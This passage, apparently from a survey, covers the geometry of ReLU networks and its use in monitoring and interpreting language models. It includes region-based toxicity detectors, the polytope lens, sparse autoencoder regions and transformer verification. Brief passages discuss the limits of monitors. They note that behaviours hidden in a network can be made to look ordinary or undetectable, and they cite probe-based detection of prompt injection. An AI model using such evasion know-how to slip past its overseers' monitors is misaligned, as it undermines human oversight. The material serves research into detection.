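With δ = 5% and 100 examples, all classified correctly, the limit is 13.6%. The limit is infinite in a region with no examples, and most test inputs land in such regions.

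They therefore also count examples from other regions, but give them less weight the more their patterns differ. An example whose pattern is at Hamming distance H gets weight exp(−H²/(2ρ²)), where ρ sets how quickly the weight falls. This gives each region a smoothed error rate and a density Pᵢ, its share of the total weight over all regions. The new bound is

smoothed error rate + (1/Pᵢ) √(ln(2/δ) / 2N),

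where N is the number of training examples. If few examples have similar patterns, Pᵢ is small and the bound is large.

This number is more useful for ranking inputs than as a guarantee. It bounds the smoothed error, which can differ from the error in the region. The proof also requires the network to be fixed before the examples are drawn, but the network was trained on those same examples. In practice, Ji and colleagues choose ρ and δ by testing on separate data and compute patterns only for the last ReLU layer.

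The natural alternative is to use the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. The table compares the two methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Task | Network | Region density (AUROC) | Entropy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the network's own errors | VGG16 | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| | ResNet50 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| Detect photographs of house numbers | VGG16 | 88.6% | 86.9% |
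| | ResNet50 | 91.5% | 85.8% |

Region density helps detect unfamiliar images, but it is no better than entropy at predicting ordinary mistakes, and entropy takes much less computation. A classifier can use either measure to decline uncertain cases. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on the accepted images from 70–73% to 90–92%, averaged over different thresholds.

### What Hamming distance leaves out

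Gaines and Bi warn that Hamming distance misses repeated crossings of a bent boundary, and this applies to monitors too. For example, a neuron with pre-activation |x1| − 1 is active at both x1 = 2 and x1 = −2. If all training inputs lie near 2 and a monitor records only this neuron, it cannot distinguish −2 from them. Recording the first layer as well reveals the difference, because ReLU(x1) switches off and ReLU(−x1) switches on between 2 and −2. The Hamming distance is then 2, although neurons change state four times as x1 moves from 2 to −2.

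Counting every crossing would require a search through the connectivity graph, and would still miss other differences, such as the one between the inputs (1, 0) and (100, 0), which lie in the same region. Hamming distance also gives every neuron equal weight, however much its boundary affects the output. One advantage of Hamming distance over ordinary distances between activations is that it stays the same when a neuron is rescaled without changing the function.

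### Toxic text in language models

*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) applies similar measurements to language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, the researchers study a set of neurons that process each token separately. These neurons use a smooth relative of ReLU, so the researchers count a neuron as active if its pre-activation is positive. For each token, they compute the share of active neurons and the distance to the nearest boundary, which is the smallest value of |zᵢ|/‖wᵢ‖ over all neurons i, where zᵢ is the neuron's pre-activation and wᵢ is its weight vector.

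Seven features per layer summarize these quantities over the whole text:

- the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the share of active neurons
- the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the distance to the nearest boundary

This gives 224 features each for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and 560 for Llama2-70B. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict toxicity from these features, using labelled texts.

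The toxic texts in the main test were either Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw, a public dataset labelled by human raters, or general texts into which the researchers had inserted a toxic sentence at a random position. With features from all layers, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 99.2% on Llama2-7B and 98.5% on Mistral-7B. With features from the first three layers, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 94.7% and 93.7%. Six ready-made toxicity classifiers scored between 65.2% and 82.1%.

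Geometry probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The new classifier was trained on examples from this dataset, while the ready-made ones were trained on others. The choice of harmless texts matters even more. The main text lists harmless Wikipedia comments among them, but an appendix indicates that the toxicity evaluations left these comments out. If so, every Wikipedia comment in the test was toxic, and a classifier could succeed by recognizing the source. In a separate experiment, the features distinguished harmless Wikipedia comments from six other kinds of text with an AUROC of 99.3%. Including the harmless comments in the toxicity test lowered the linear classifier's score to 89.8% on Llama2-7B and 88.1% on Mistral-7B.

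An inserted sentence from an unrelated source may also stand out because it doesn't fit the surrounding text, whether or not it is toxic. Inserting harmless sentences into other texts would control for this.

On the official test of the Jigsaw competition, Balestriero and colleagues report 99.88% with Llama2-7B, above the leaderboard's best score of 98.85%. The harmless and toxic comments in this test come from the same source, so it avoids the first problem. But a score this close to perfect is surprising, because the researchers found mislabelled comments in the training data. Linear classifiers that used 10% of the training labels averaged only about 86%.

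### Regions or ordinary probes

A linear probe is a simpler alternative that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights learned from examples. Patterns and boundary distances are computed from the pre-activations and the network's weights, so a flexible enough classifier with access to the pre-activations could do at least as well, given enough data. Region features could still be preferable if they are easier to learn from or take less computation. A fair test would train a linear probe and a region-based detector on the same texts from the same model, which the comparison with six ready-made classifiers doesn't do.

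Later studies show that simple methods are strong competitors on similar tasks. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It identifies toxic English text with an F1 score above 0.90, using at most ten features and no additional trained classifier. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of toxic texts caught. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) trains probes on hidden activations to moderate prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trains a linear probe on every layer and combines the most informative neurons, using seven public safety datasets. These studies use different data from Balestriero and colleagues, so we can't tell from their scores which approach is better.

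Toxicity may be an easy test. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a toxicity probe's confidence largely to a few features in early layers that respond to derogatory words. This would also explain why Balestriero and colleagues got most of their accuracy from only three layers. For sentiment and reasoning, individual features predicted the probe's score poorly, so success on toxicity may not carry over to subtler properties.

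More complicated detectors don't always work better. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) looks for signs that a model has read text containing instructions planted by an attacker. Linear probes on a single layer averaged an AUROC of 96.4%, while one type of nonlinear probe averaged 89.7%.

### Unusual inputs and harmful computations

A monitor that checks only whether an activation pattern is familiar can't determine whether a computation is harmful. A road sign covered in snow may produce a new pattern and still get the right label. In a language model, a polite question in a rare language may produce a more unusual pattern than a common insult. If the training data contain many examples of a harmful behaviour, the monitor will classify its patterns as familiar.

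Toxicity classifiers and probes learn from examples that people have labelled as harmful, so they can recognize harm in familiar patterns but may miss kinds of harm that the labels don't cover. An unfamiliar pattern is still a good reason to ask a person to check an input or to switch to a backup system. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that if alarms become more frequent over time, the inputs have probably drifted away from the training data and the network may need an update.

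Someone who deliberately hides a behaviour in a network can try to make its activation patterns look ordinary. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some behaviours can be hidden so that no efficient test detects them.

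## Reading a network's computation from its regions

A monitor can flag an unusual input, but it doesn't explain what the network does with it. The regions can also supply that explanation. In a small network the explanations are exact, although each one holds only inside its own region. Researchers have tried to extend them to image classifiers and language models, which have far too many regions to read one by one. None of the region-based work below identified a computation that matters for safety and then confirmed it by changing the network. Some of the same researchers ran the most successful such test, on a small language model, after they had switched from studying regions to studying weights.

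### What a local affine map explains

In the right wedge, the two-neuron example outputs 2x1, so x2 has no effect at an input such as (3, 1). *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) extends such explanations to neurons with any number of linear pieces. One formula and one list of inequalities still explain the output on all inputs with the same pattern.

A formula that holds only in a tiny region can mislead. The earlier network computes x plus a thousandth of a ten-layer sawtooth. In half of its regions, the local affine map has a negative slope, so raising x lowers the output. But the output falls by only about 0.00002 before the next region begins, and raising x by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.1. We have to combine the formulas from many regions to learn what a noticeable change in x would do.

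Gradient-based explanations have the same weakness. The gradient of an output measures how fast that output changes with each input, and inside a region it equals the corresponding row of the local affine map's matrix. At (3, 1), the gradient is (2, 0). One backward pass computes it, even for a large network, but it doesn't show where the region ends. In the left wedge, the gradient is (0, 0), as if neither input mattered.

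A common remedy is to add up the gradient's effects along a path between two inputs. The output falls from 6 to 4 between (3, 1) and (1, 3). Half of the straight path between them lies in the right wedge and half in the top wedge, so this method attributes −3 to x1 and +1 to x2. If we instead raise x2 first and then lower x1, the path crosses the boundary at (3, 3), and the attributions are −2 to x1 and 0 to x2. Both pairs add up to the actual change of −2, so the network alone doesn't determine how much of the change belongs to each input.

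### Asking "why" and "why not"

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* includes the boundaries in the explanation. The method is for controllers that choose the action with the highest score, and it works on fully connected ReLU networks. To explain why a network chose a class for a given input, it takes these steps:

1. Run the network on the input and write down the inequalities of its activation region.
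2. For every other class, add an inequality stating that the chosen class scores higher.
3. Remove the redundant inequalities with linear programs, and return the rest.

Suppose, as in the previous section, that class A scores y and class B always scores 1. For the input (3, 1), the method returns x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 > 0 and 2x1 > 1. Every input that satisfies all three belongs to class A. But the second inequality isn't a reason for the decision, because (1, 3) violates it and still belongs to class A, with a score of 4. The paper calls such a list minimally complete, but it is minimal only as a description of one piece of the input space, so it can include inequalities that don't affect the decision.

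To explain why the network did not predict another class, the method first checks whether that class wins anywhere in the same region. In the right wedge, B wins where x1 < 0.5, so the network did not predict B for (3, 1) because 2x1 − 1 is positive there. If the other class never wins in the region, the method switches the state of one neuron, then of two, and so on, until it finds a region where that class wins. It then returns the inequalities that differ between the two regions.

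At (−3, 1), for example, both neurons are inactive and B wins. A can't win in this region but can win in the top wedge, so a possible answer to "why not A?" is that x1 + x2 is not positive. This is more useful than a gradient of zero, but it isn't the only answer. The bottom wedge is also one neuron away, so "x1 − x2 is not positive" is equally valid, although reaching class A that way takes a larger change to the input. Making x1 + x2 positive is also not enough for A to win. At (−3, 3.5), x1 + x2 is positive, but the score of A is only 0.5 and B still wins. A complete answer would also need the inequality under which A wins in the new region.

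According to the paper, the number of linear programs needed for a "why" explanation is proportional to the number of neurons n, but this leaves out the growing time that each program takes. A "why not" explanation can require checking up to 2ⁿ patterns. As written, the algorithm tries every pattern at each distance. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, there are 300 patterns at distance 1, 44,850 at distance 2 and about 4.5 million at distance 3. No input produces most of these, since a region in a network with five inputs has at most ten neighbours on average. Crossing only real faces, as RPM does, would avoid much of the work. An earlier method, PICE, lists all regions first, which is rarely feasible, and its faster version gives only a probability that the explanation is right.

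Each inequality has a coefficient for every input, so the list becomes unreadable when there are many inputs. The paper suggests training networks so that most weights are zero, or describing a region by its corners. Its claim that a region with D inputs has at most 2ᴰ corners, however large the network, is wrong, because a region with two inputs can be a hexagon, which has six corners rather than the four this limit allows. The paper reports no experiments and no tests with users, so it is unknown whether these explanations help anyone judge a controller's safety.

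### Why some researchers preferred regions to directions

A useful description of a large network must cover many inputs at once. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms that networks have learned, usually starts from neurons or from directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the AI safety company Conjecture argued that neither is the right basic unit. They call an activation region a "polytope".

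Single neurons often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions can separate such meanings, but if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, the feature directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another. ReLUs can remove small amounts of interference by keeping a neuron inactive, but then the effect of a direction depends on which neurons are active.

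It also depends on the size of the activations. When Black and colleagues multiplied all activations in one layer by a large enough factor, InceptionV1 changed its label for a cougar to cheetah, although the activations' direction stayed the same. The neuron h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2) from the first section shows how this can happen. It is inactive at (0.5, 0.2) but active at (1.5, 0.6), three times as far from the origin in the same direction.

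They therefore proposed defining a feature as a group of nearby regions with similar affine maps. The regions lie in the space of a hidden layer's activations, and each is labelled by its spline code, the activation pattern of a chosen series of layers. Neighbouring regions differ in the state of one neuron, so their maps differ only by that neuron's contribution. In the example, crossing from the right wedge to the top wedge changes the map from (2, 0) to (1, 1). The difference, (1, −1), is the incoming weights of h2 multiplied by its outgoing weight. If no neuron has unusually large weights, the Hamming distance between two patterns should therefore roughly indicate how different their maps are.

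### Three predictions

Black and colleagues predicted that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with one meaning. They collected activations from InceptionV1 and from the language model GPT-2 Small and grouped them with HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm. Most groups had one recognizable meaning, such as a type of animal, DNA strings or an emotional state. Clustering the activation patterns by Hamming distance also produced meaningful groups. One contained "http" and "https", and another contained different terms for the patients in medical trials.

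These groups show that the networks represent similar inputs in similar ways, which would also be true if features were directions. A more direct test would be to check whether regions separate the meanings of a direction that has several. Black and colleagues examined directions they found by splitting activations into additive parts. Each had mostly one meaning across all regions, which is evidence for the view they wanted to improve on, that features are directions.

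They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between inputs with different meanings. To measure density, they divided the Hamming distance between two images' patterns by the distance between their activations. In the trained InceptionV1, density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network. However, a classifier has to produce different outputs for different classes, so we should expect some difference in its late neurons under any theory of features.

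The last prediction was that boundaries mark where a direction stops having its usual meaning. If so, the predicted class should change where a scaled activation crosses many boundaries. Black and colleagues found that the boundaries were concentrated about halfway between the original activation and the origin. As they scaled activations up, the boundaries became less dense, but the class still changed. They suggest that large activations can move a long way in later layers even if the affine maps are similar.

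The predicted class can change without any neuron changing state, because it changes where two scores are equal, and that can happen inside a region. In the example classifier, A's score overtakes B's at x1 = 0.5, in the middle of the right wedge.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that networks have too many regions to list. One InceptionV1 layer that Black and colleagues studied has 40,768 inputs, and no list of its regions could be complete. They reply that researchers can use activation patterns to group regions without listing them. But clustering puts each activation in exactly one group, so a group for photographs of dogs on beaches doesn't separate the dog from the beach. Sharkey acknowledged in a reply to readers that clustering doesn't break a representation into parts, and that a group's single meaning may combine several features. Black and colleagues propose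 looking for combinations of patterns that can be active together, but don't develop a method for finding them.

Many boundaries also barely change the function, yet Hamming distance counts them all equally. Weighting each neuron by the change it makes to the affine map would help, but that change depends on which other neurons are active, so the weights would differ from region to region.

Another objection is that transformers rescale each activation vector to a roughly standard length before most layers use it. A meaning that depends on length would be hard to preserve, so training should favour encoding meaning in directions. Sharkey agreed that this seemed reasonable, but pointed out that directions and regions can both be meaningful. If every boundary passes through the origin, as in the two-neuron example, each region contains all positive multiples of its points, so it is a set of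 directions. Attention, which multiplies activations from different positions in a text, remained an open problem for the polytope lens.

Black and colleagues wrote that they were "not sure" whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. When they tested the three predictions, they didn't alter any group of regions to see whether the network's behaviour changed as the group's meaning would suggest. They also didn't study a computation chosen for its importance to safety.

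Sharkey later co-wrote an early paper on sparse autoencoders, which are used to find directions. The blogger agarriga writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that Sharkey's group later gave up sparse autoencoders for theoretical reasons and began to decompose weights instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) still cites the polytope lens as a method that lists regions to extract exact rules, but Black and colleagues grouped samples of activations and extracted no such rules.

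### Sparse autoencoders have regions too

A sparse autoencoder computes its features z from a model's activation vector x, then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ρ(Wx + b), and the reconstruction is Uz + c.

The function ρ determines which features stay active. It can be ReLU; JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero; or TopK, which keeps only the K largest values. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) points out that in each case the reconstruction is affine wherever the set of active features is fixed. The autoencoder is therefore a one-layer network with its own regions, although the reconstruction can be discontinuous at the boundaries between them if ρ is TopK or JumpReLU with a positive threshold.

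For TopK, the regions have a neat description. Let wᵢ be the weights of feature i and bᵢ its bias. Multiplying out gives

‖x − wᵢ‖² − (‖wᵢ‖² + 2bᵢ) = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every feature, so the K features with the largest pre-activations are those whose weight vectors are nearest to x, after an adjustment to each squared distance. Dividing the input space according to which K features are largest gives a power diagram of order K. Budd and colleagues prove that TopK autoencoders can produce exactly these diagrams.

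This clarifies how sparse autoencoders relate to the clustering in the polytope lens. K-means clustering replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster, as if only one feature could be active at a time. A sparse autoencoder lets several features combine and uses the same features in many regions. The most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder would choose the best directions separately in each region, but a feature in one region would have no connection to the same-numbered feature in another. Sparse autoencoders give up some accuracy to keep features comparable across regions. In a test with 100 points in three clusters, their error was between that of k-means and that of k-means with one extra direction per cluster, as the theory predicts.

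Budd and colleagues also used the geometry to design a training method. It alternates between adjusting the encoder, which sets the regions, and solving exactly for the best decoder. On MNIST and on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, the ReLU version did better than ordinary training, especially with little data. The TopK version was often unstable on the Gemma activations.

The shape of the regions also limits which concepts an autoencoder can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies the set of activations on which one feature is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this set is everything on one side of a hyperplane. If three concepts lie along a line at small, medium and large values, a feature that switches on above a threshold can't isolate the middle one.

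In a two-dimensional experiment by Hindupur and colleagues, concepts differed in length as well as direction. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features had a perfect F1 score of 1 for a concept that a line could separate from the rest, but scored below about 0.5 for one that no line could separate. TopK has a different weakness, because it uses the same number of features, K, for every input. On five concepts with between 6 and 126 dimensions, it explained 80% of a concept's variation only when K exceeded the concept's dimension. Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, whose features respond to distance from a learned point. It scored 1 on both concepts in the first experiment and had the most specific features on activations from an image model. They don't claim that it is best for every purpose.

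When researchers search a model for safety-relevant concepts, one type of autoencoder can miss a concept that another would find. Hindupur and colleagues mention that refusing harmful requests may involve several dimensions, but they didn't test this. Neither they nor Budd and colleagues changed a model's activations to check that it uses the features they describe. Other researchers have done such tests. In one that Budd and colleagues cite, strengthening a single feature made the language model Claude talk incessantly about the Golden Gate Bridge, but that experiment used a direction rather than regions.

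The autoencoder's own neurons also determine its boundaries, which may not match any boundary in the model it is meant to explain. Budd and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights produce features that score about as well for interpretability as those from trained transformers. An exact description of an autoencoder can therefore be a poor description of the model.

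### Removing redundant parameters first

Functional dimension suggests a different approach. If many parameter changes leave the function unchanged, the weights that training produced are partly arbitrary, and a simpler equivalent set may be easier to interpret. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues at Apollo Research developed this idea in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

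The analysis starts with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the network's outputs on a dataset before and after a change to its parameters. At the original parameters, the second derivatives of this loss form a matrix proportional to JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian from the section on functional dimension. A direction with eigenvalue zero is called free, because small changes along it don't change the outputs to first order. The rank of the matrix is the batch functional dimension.

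They identify three sources of free directions:

- the activations in a layer are linearly dependent
- the gradients passed back to a layer are linearly dependent
- several ReLUs are active on exactly the same inputs

The two-neuron example has the last kind if all data come from the right wedge. We can shift weight from h2 to h1, as in the section on functional dimension, until h1 has the weights (2, 0) and h2 has (0, 0). A single neuron then computes 2x1, and the weights make it obvious that x2 does not affect the output.

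However, the simplified network is correct only for the data. At (1, 3), in the top wedge, it outputs 2, while the original network outputs 4. If a network had a harmful behaviour that no input in the dataset triggered, this kind of simplification could remove that behaviour from the explanation even though the real network still had it.

Counting only exact zeros is also too strict, because it misses directions that change the outputs by a negligible amount. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define an effective number of parameters that depends on a tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose behavioural loss is below ε. The effective number is twice the rate at which log V grows with log ε. For one parameter w with loss w², the settings below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so the effective number is 1. With loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so the effective number is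 ½. If the loss is c²w² + w⁴ for some small c, the effective number is about ½ when ε is much larger than c⁴ and about 1 when it is much smaller. How to choose ε is an open problem.

To simplify real networks, the paper proposes the Interaction Basis, which rewrites each layer's activations to remove the two kinds of linear dependence. This basis doesn't remove the redundancy from ReLUs that are active together, which is the kind most closely tied to regions. The paper gives some evidence that the rewritten parts interact less with one another. It contributes definitions, theoretical arguments and techniques, but no testable explanation of a particular behaviour.

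### Splitting the weights into parts

Later work looks for directions that are free on some inputs and needed on others. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) finds both these directions and the inputs on which they are free, so nobody has to choose the groups of inputs in advance. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) improved the approach and applied it to a complete language model. Their group at Goodfire includes Braun and Sharkey, who both worked on the polytope lens.

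Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes to one direction. It trains the split so that each input needs as few parts as possible. The first layer of the two-neuron example splits into two such parts. One adds x1 to both neurons, and the other adds x2 to h1 and subtracts it from h2. At (3, 1) the x2 part is unnecessary, because removing any fraction of it leaves the output at 6. At (1, 3) the network needs both parts. This gives the same explanation as the start of the section, without a list of regions.

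A part counts as unnecessary only if removing it, alone or with any combination of other unnecessary parts, leaves the output unchanged. At (−3, 1), the correct output is 0, and removing both parts still gives 0. But removing only the x1 part gives h1 = 1 and an output of 1, so that part is needed to keep h1 inactive. To catch such cases, the method searches during training for the removals that change the output most. The search can't try every combination, so it makes the explanation more trustworthy but doesn't prove it correct.

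Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They traced how the parts interact when the model predicts a gendered pronoun or closes a bracket, and they edited the weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions. They present the edit as a proof of concept that such changes can be predictable. The edit changed a computation they had already identified, which researchers never achieved with the polytope lens. Predicting emotions is not in itself a safety problem, though, and the method doesn't use the arrangement of regions. Unlike the polytope lens, it also applies to attention layers.

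## What carries over to language models

Almost all current language models are transformers. Most parts of a transformer are not piecewise affine, so the exact description by regions does not cover the whole model. Researchers have extended the geometry to simplified transformers, computed exact linear formulas at single inputs, and gone back to training models with ReLU. They have also used verifiers to prove properties of small transformers and of single attention heads in a larger one. The guarantees about the text of large models come from searching over token sequences, which does not use regions.

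### A transformer block, part by part

A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention adds information from other tokens to every vector. A feed-forward layer, a small network with one hidden layer, then processes each vector separately and adds its output to that vector. A normalization step usually comes before each update. After the last block, an affine output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

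An attention head computes a query from the current token's vector, and a key and a value from every token it can see. The score of a token is the inner product of the query and that token's key. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Suppose each token is a single number, a text consists of a and then b, and queries, keys and values all equal the tokens. The scores at b are ab and b², so the output is

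wa + (1 − w)b, with w = 1/(1 + exp(b² − ab)).

For a = 1 and b = 2, the attention weights are 0.12 and 0.88 and the output is 1.88. If the weights stayed fixed, the output would be linear in a and b. If only b stays fixed, the scores are affine in a but the weights are not. If both vary, the scores are not affine either, because they contain a product of a and b.

Normalization divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. It turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into about (0.85, 1.13). The outputs for all nonzero two-dimensional vectors form a circle, which no finite set of affine pieces can produce.

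The feed-forward layer is piecewise affine if it uses ReLU, but many models use smooth alternatives such as GELU or SiLU(z) = z/(1 + exp(−z)). SiLU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.28, although these differences can add up over thousands of neurons. SwiGLU, a gated activation, multiplies the SiLU of one weighted sum by another weighted sum. Replacing SiLU with ReLU doesn't remove this product, so the boundaries of later neurons can still be curved. With ReLU(x1) · x2, for example, a later neuron's boundary can be the curve x1x2 = 1.

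| Part | What holds exactly |
|---|---|
| Skip connections, output layer | affine |
| Normalization | affine only if the scale stays fixed |
| Attention scores | affine in the other tokens if the query stays fixed |
| Attention output | linear in the values if the weights stay fixed |
| Feed-forward layer with ReLU | piecewise affine in its normalized input |
| With squared ReLU, or ReLU as a gate | piecewise quadratic, on regions with flat sides |
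| With GELU, SiLU or SwiGLU | smooth, with no regions |

*Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated activation in modern language models, citing Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral, which date from 2023 to 2025. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports that Gemma 3 uses an approximate GELU, and *Training nGPT* (2026) reports that the Nemotron-3 architecture uses squared ReLU. None of these models has a piecewise affine feed-forward layer.

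### About 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ regions in one layer

Even a model with plain ReLU would have far too many regions to list. Take one feed-forward layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 neurons, which is a realistic size. If its hyperplanes are in general position, the formula for one hidden layer gives

C(16384, 0) + C(16384, 1) + … + C(16384, 4096) ≈ 2 × 10³⁹⁹⁹

regions. Many language models have no biases, so all the hyperplanes pass through the origin. This only halves the number. Normalization doesn't help either, because every region then contains a full ray from the origin, and each ray meets the surface on which the normalized vectors lie.

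No computer can enumerate these regions, but other methods don't need to. One forward pass gives the activation pattern of an input, and 16,384 inequalities describe the region containing that input. By Gaines and Bi's theorem, regions in such a layer have on average at most 8,192 neighbours, so a program could examine all the neighbours of a typical region. There may be tens of millions of regions two steps away, so local analysis can't extend far beyond the immediate neighbours.

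Sampling is also possible. Each token falls in only one region of the layer, so a training set of ten trillion tokens reaches at most 10¹³ regions. The sample can show what happens on typical text, but it can't support a claim about all inputs. A relaxation can support such a claim because it covers every region in the input set at once. It needs at most one triangle per neuron, or 16,384 triangles, although the bound may be loose.

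### Regions for attention and for the output layer

Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, restore flat-sided regions by letting softmax give all its weight to the highest score. If the keys are fixed, each key wins on a convex polyhedron of queries. These polyhedra form a power diagram, like the regions of the TopK autoencoders in the previous section. One head with N keys has at most N of them. With H heads, the winners can combine in up to Nᴴ ways, and in a model of width d with L layers, the maximum number of regions grows like

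N^(L · min(H, d − 1)).

The derivation uses tropical geometry, which replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with addition, so that polynomials become piecewise affine functions. For 1,024 tokens and the 12 heads and 12 layers of GPT-2 small, the expression is about 10⁴³³, ignoring constant factors.

Real softmax still gives the highest-scoring token the most weight, but its output is not affine. If one of two tokens scores 6 higher than the other, it gets 99.8% of the weight, close to the simplified model. If it scores only 0.2 higher, it gets 55%. Su and Liu prove that the error shrinks exponentially with distance from the boundaries. The keys also change with the text, so the count applies only to one fixed set of keys.

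The output layer needs no approximation. If token j has output weights Wⱼ and bias bⱼ, its score for the final vector z is Wⱼ·z + bⱼ, and the vectors for which it has the highest score form a convex polyhedron. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) treats each such polyhedron as a concept and a union of several as a category such as "pet". It also traces the polyhedra back through earlier layers to read out which token an intermediate vector encodes. In the paper's tests, this recovered the correct fact when misleading text in the prompt interfered with the model's answer.

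This description is more useful than a region count, which Ma and Wolfinger say does not by itself make a model interpretable. The polyhedron for "dog" contains the vectors for which "dog" is the most likely next token. But a plan to deceive someone could span thousands of ordinary tokens, so no single polyhedron needs to correspond to it.

### Exact formulas at one input

Golden keeps the real softmax, normalization and activations. For a given text, the method computes the attention weights, the normalization scales and the nonlinear factors of the activations, then treats them as constants. In a model without biases, everything else is linear, so the output vector is the sum of the input token vectors, each multiplied by its own matrix. For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, this formula reproduced the output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. Golden applied it to models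 with up to 70 billion parameters.

A few directions account for most of each matrix. Some of these directions, for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", correspond to tokens about bridges and local geography, including the Golden Gate Bridge.

In a ReLU network without biases, freezing the activation pattern gives the local affine map, which holds throughout a region. In a language model, the frozen formula holds only at the input where it was computed. For example, SiLU has the value 1.76 at z = 2, so freezing the ratio of output to input gives the formula 0.88z. Raising z to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109. The frozen formula predicts an increase of 0.088, while the ordinary derivative predicts 0.109.

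Reproducing the model's output exactly at one input is also weak evidence for an explanation, because infinitely many matrices send a given nonzero vector to a given output. Golden's matrices may still reveal something about how the model combined its inputs, but testing this would require changing the inputs or the model.

### Language models with ReLU

Another option is to change the model instead of the geometry. Several groups have trained language models with ReLU because inactive neurons save computation, and their results also show how much performance a model would lose by using a more tractable activation.

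Using ReLU instead of SiLU seems to reduce quality only slightly in models of moderate size. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared the two in 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens each. Their final losses were about equal, and the SiLU model was slightly more accurate on tasks. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters switched from SiLU to ReLU during training. The loss jumped at the switch but soon recovered, and the models ended up better than ones trained with ReLU throughout. The computer could then skip about 90% of the weights in two of the feed-forward layer's three matrices. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) also converts small models to ReLU by brief fine-tuning, on the reasoning that a smooth activation keeps neurons from dying early in training.

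ReLU's disadvantage may grow with model size. *Training nGPT* compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage grew with size, and its training loss was up to 1% lower, which could save 20–25% of the training time. The comparison also changes the gating, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ReLU.

These models are still not piecewise affine, because attention and normalization remain. Some conversions also keep a product in the feed-forward layer. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes one of these, TurboSparse, which applies ReLU to both factors of the gated unit and then multiplies them. TurboSparse recovers most of the original model's benchmark performance, but each neuron computes a quadratic function wherever it is active.

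### Proofs about transformers

A transformer doesn't have to be piecewise affine to be verified, since verifiers can relax any operation they can bound. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both accept transformers, although the two transformers in the 2025 competition were very small.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) verified larger transformers in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. They used sentiment classifiers with up to six layers of width 512, and TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, all with ReLU in the feed-forward layers. For each model, they checked whether the predicted sentiment stays the same if one word's vector changes by at most a given distance.

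Their improvement concerns the product of a query entry q and a key entry k. If both lie between −1 and 1, two planes bound the product from above:

qk ≤ 1 + q − k and qk ≤ 1 − q + k.

Earlier work used the same plane for every product. Because the smaller of two numbers u₁ and u₂ equals u₁ − ReLU(u₁ − u₂), Liu and colleagues can apply the standard lower bound ReLU(z) ≥ αz and choose the best α for each product. This proved robustness for distances up to 3.6 times as large as before in six-layer models, and up to about 2.7 times as large in TinyBERT. Their standard models are easier to verify than ordinary transformers because the normalization does not divide by a computed scale.

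Softmax causes a separate loss of precision. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) assumes that a verifier has only an interval for each score and must find the worst weighted average of fixed values. The paper proves that this worst case occurs with every score at one end of its interval. Once the values are sorted, only n + 1 candidates need to be checked for n tokens. No sound method that uses only these intervals can give a tighter bound.

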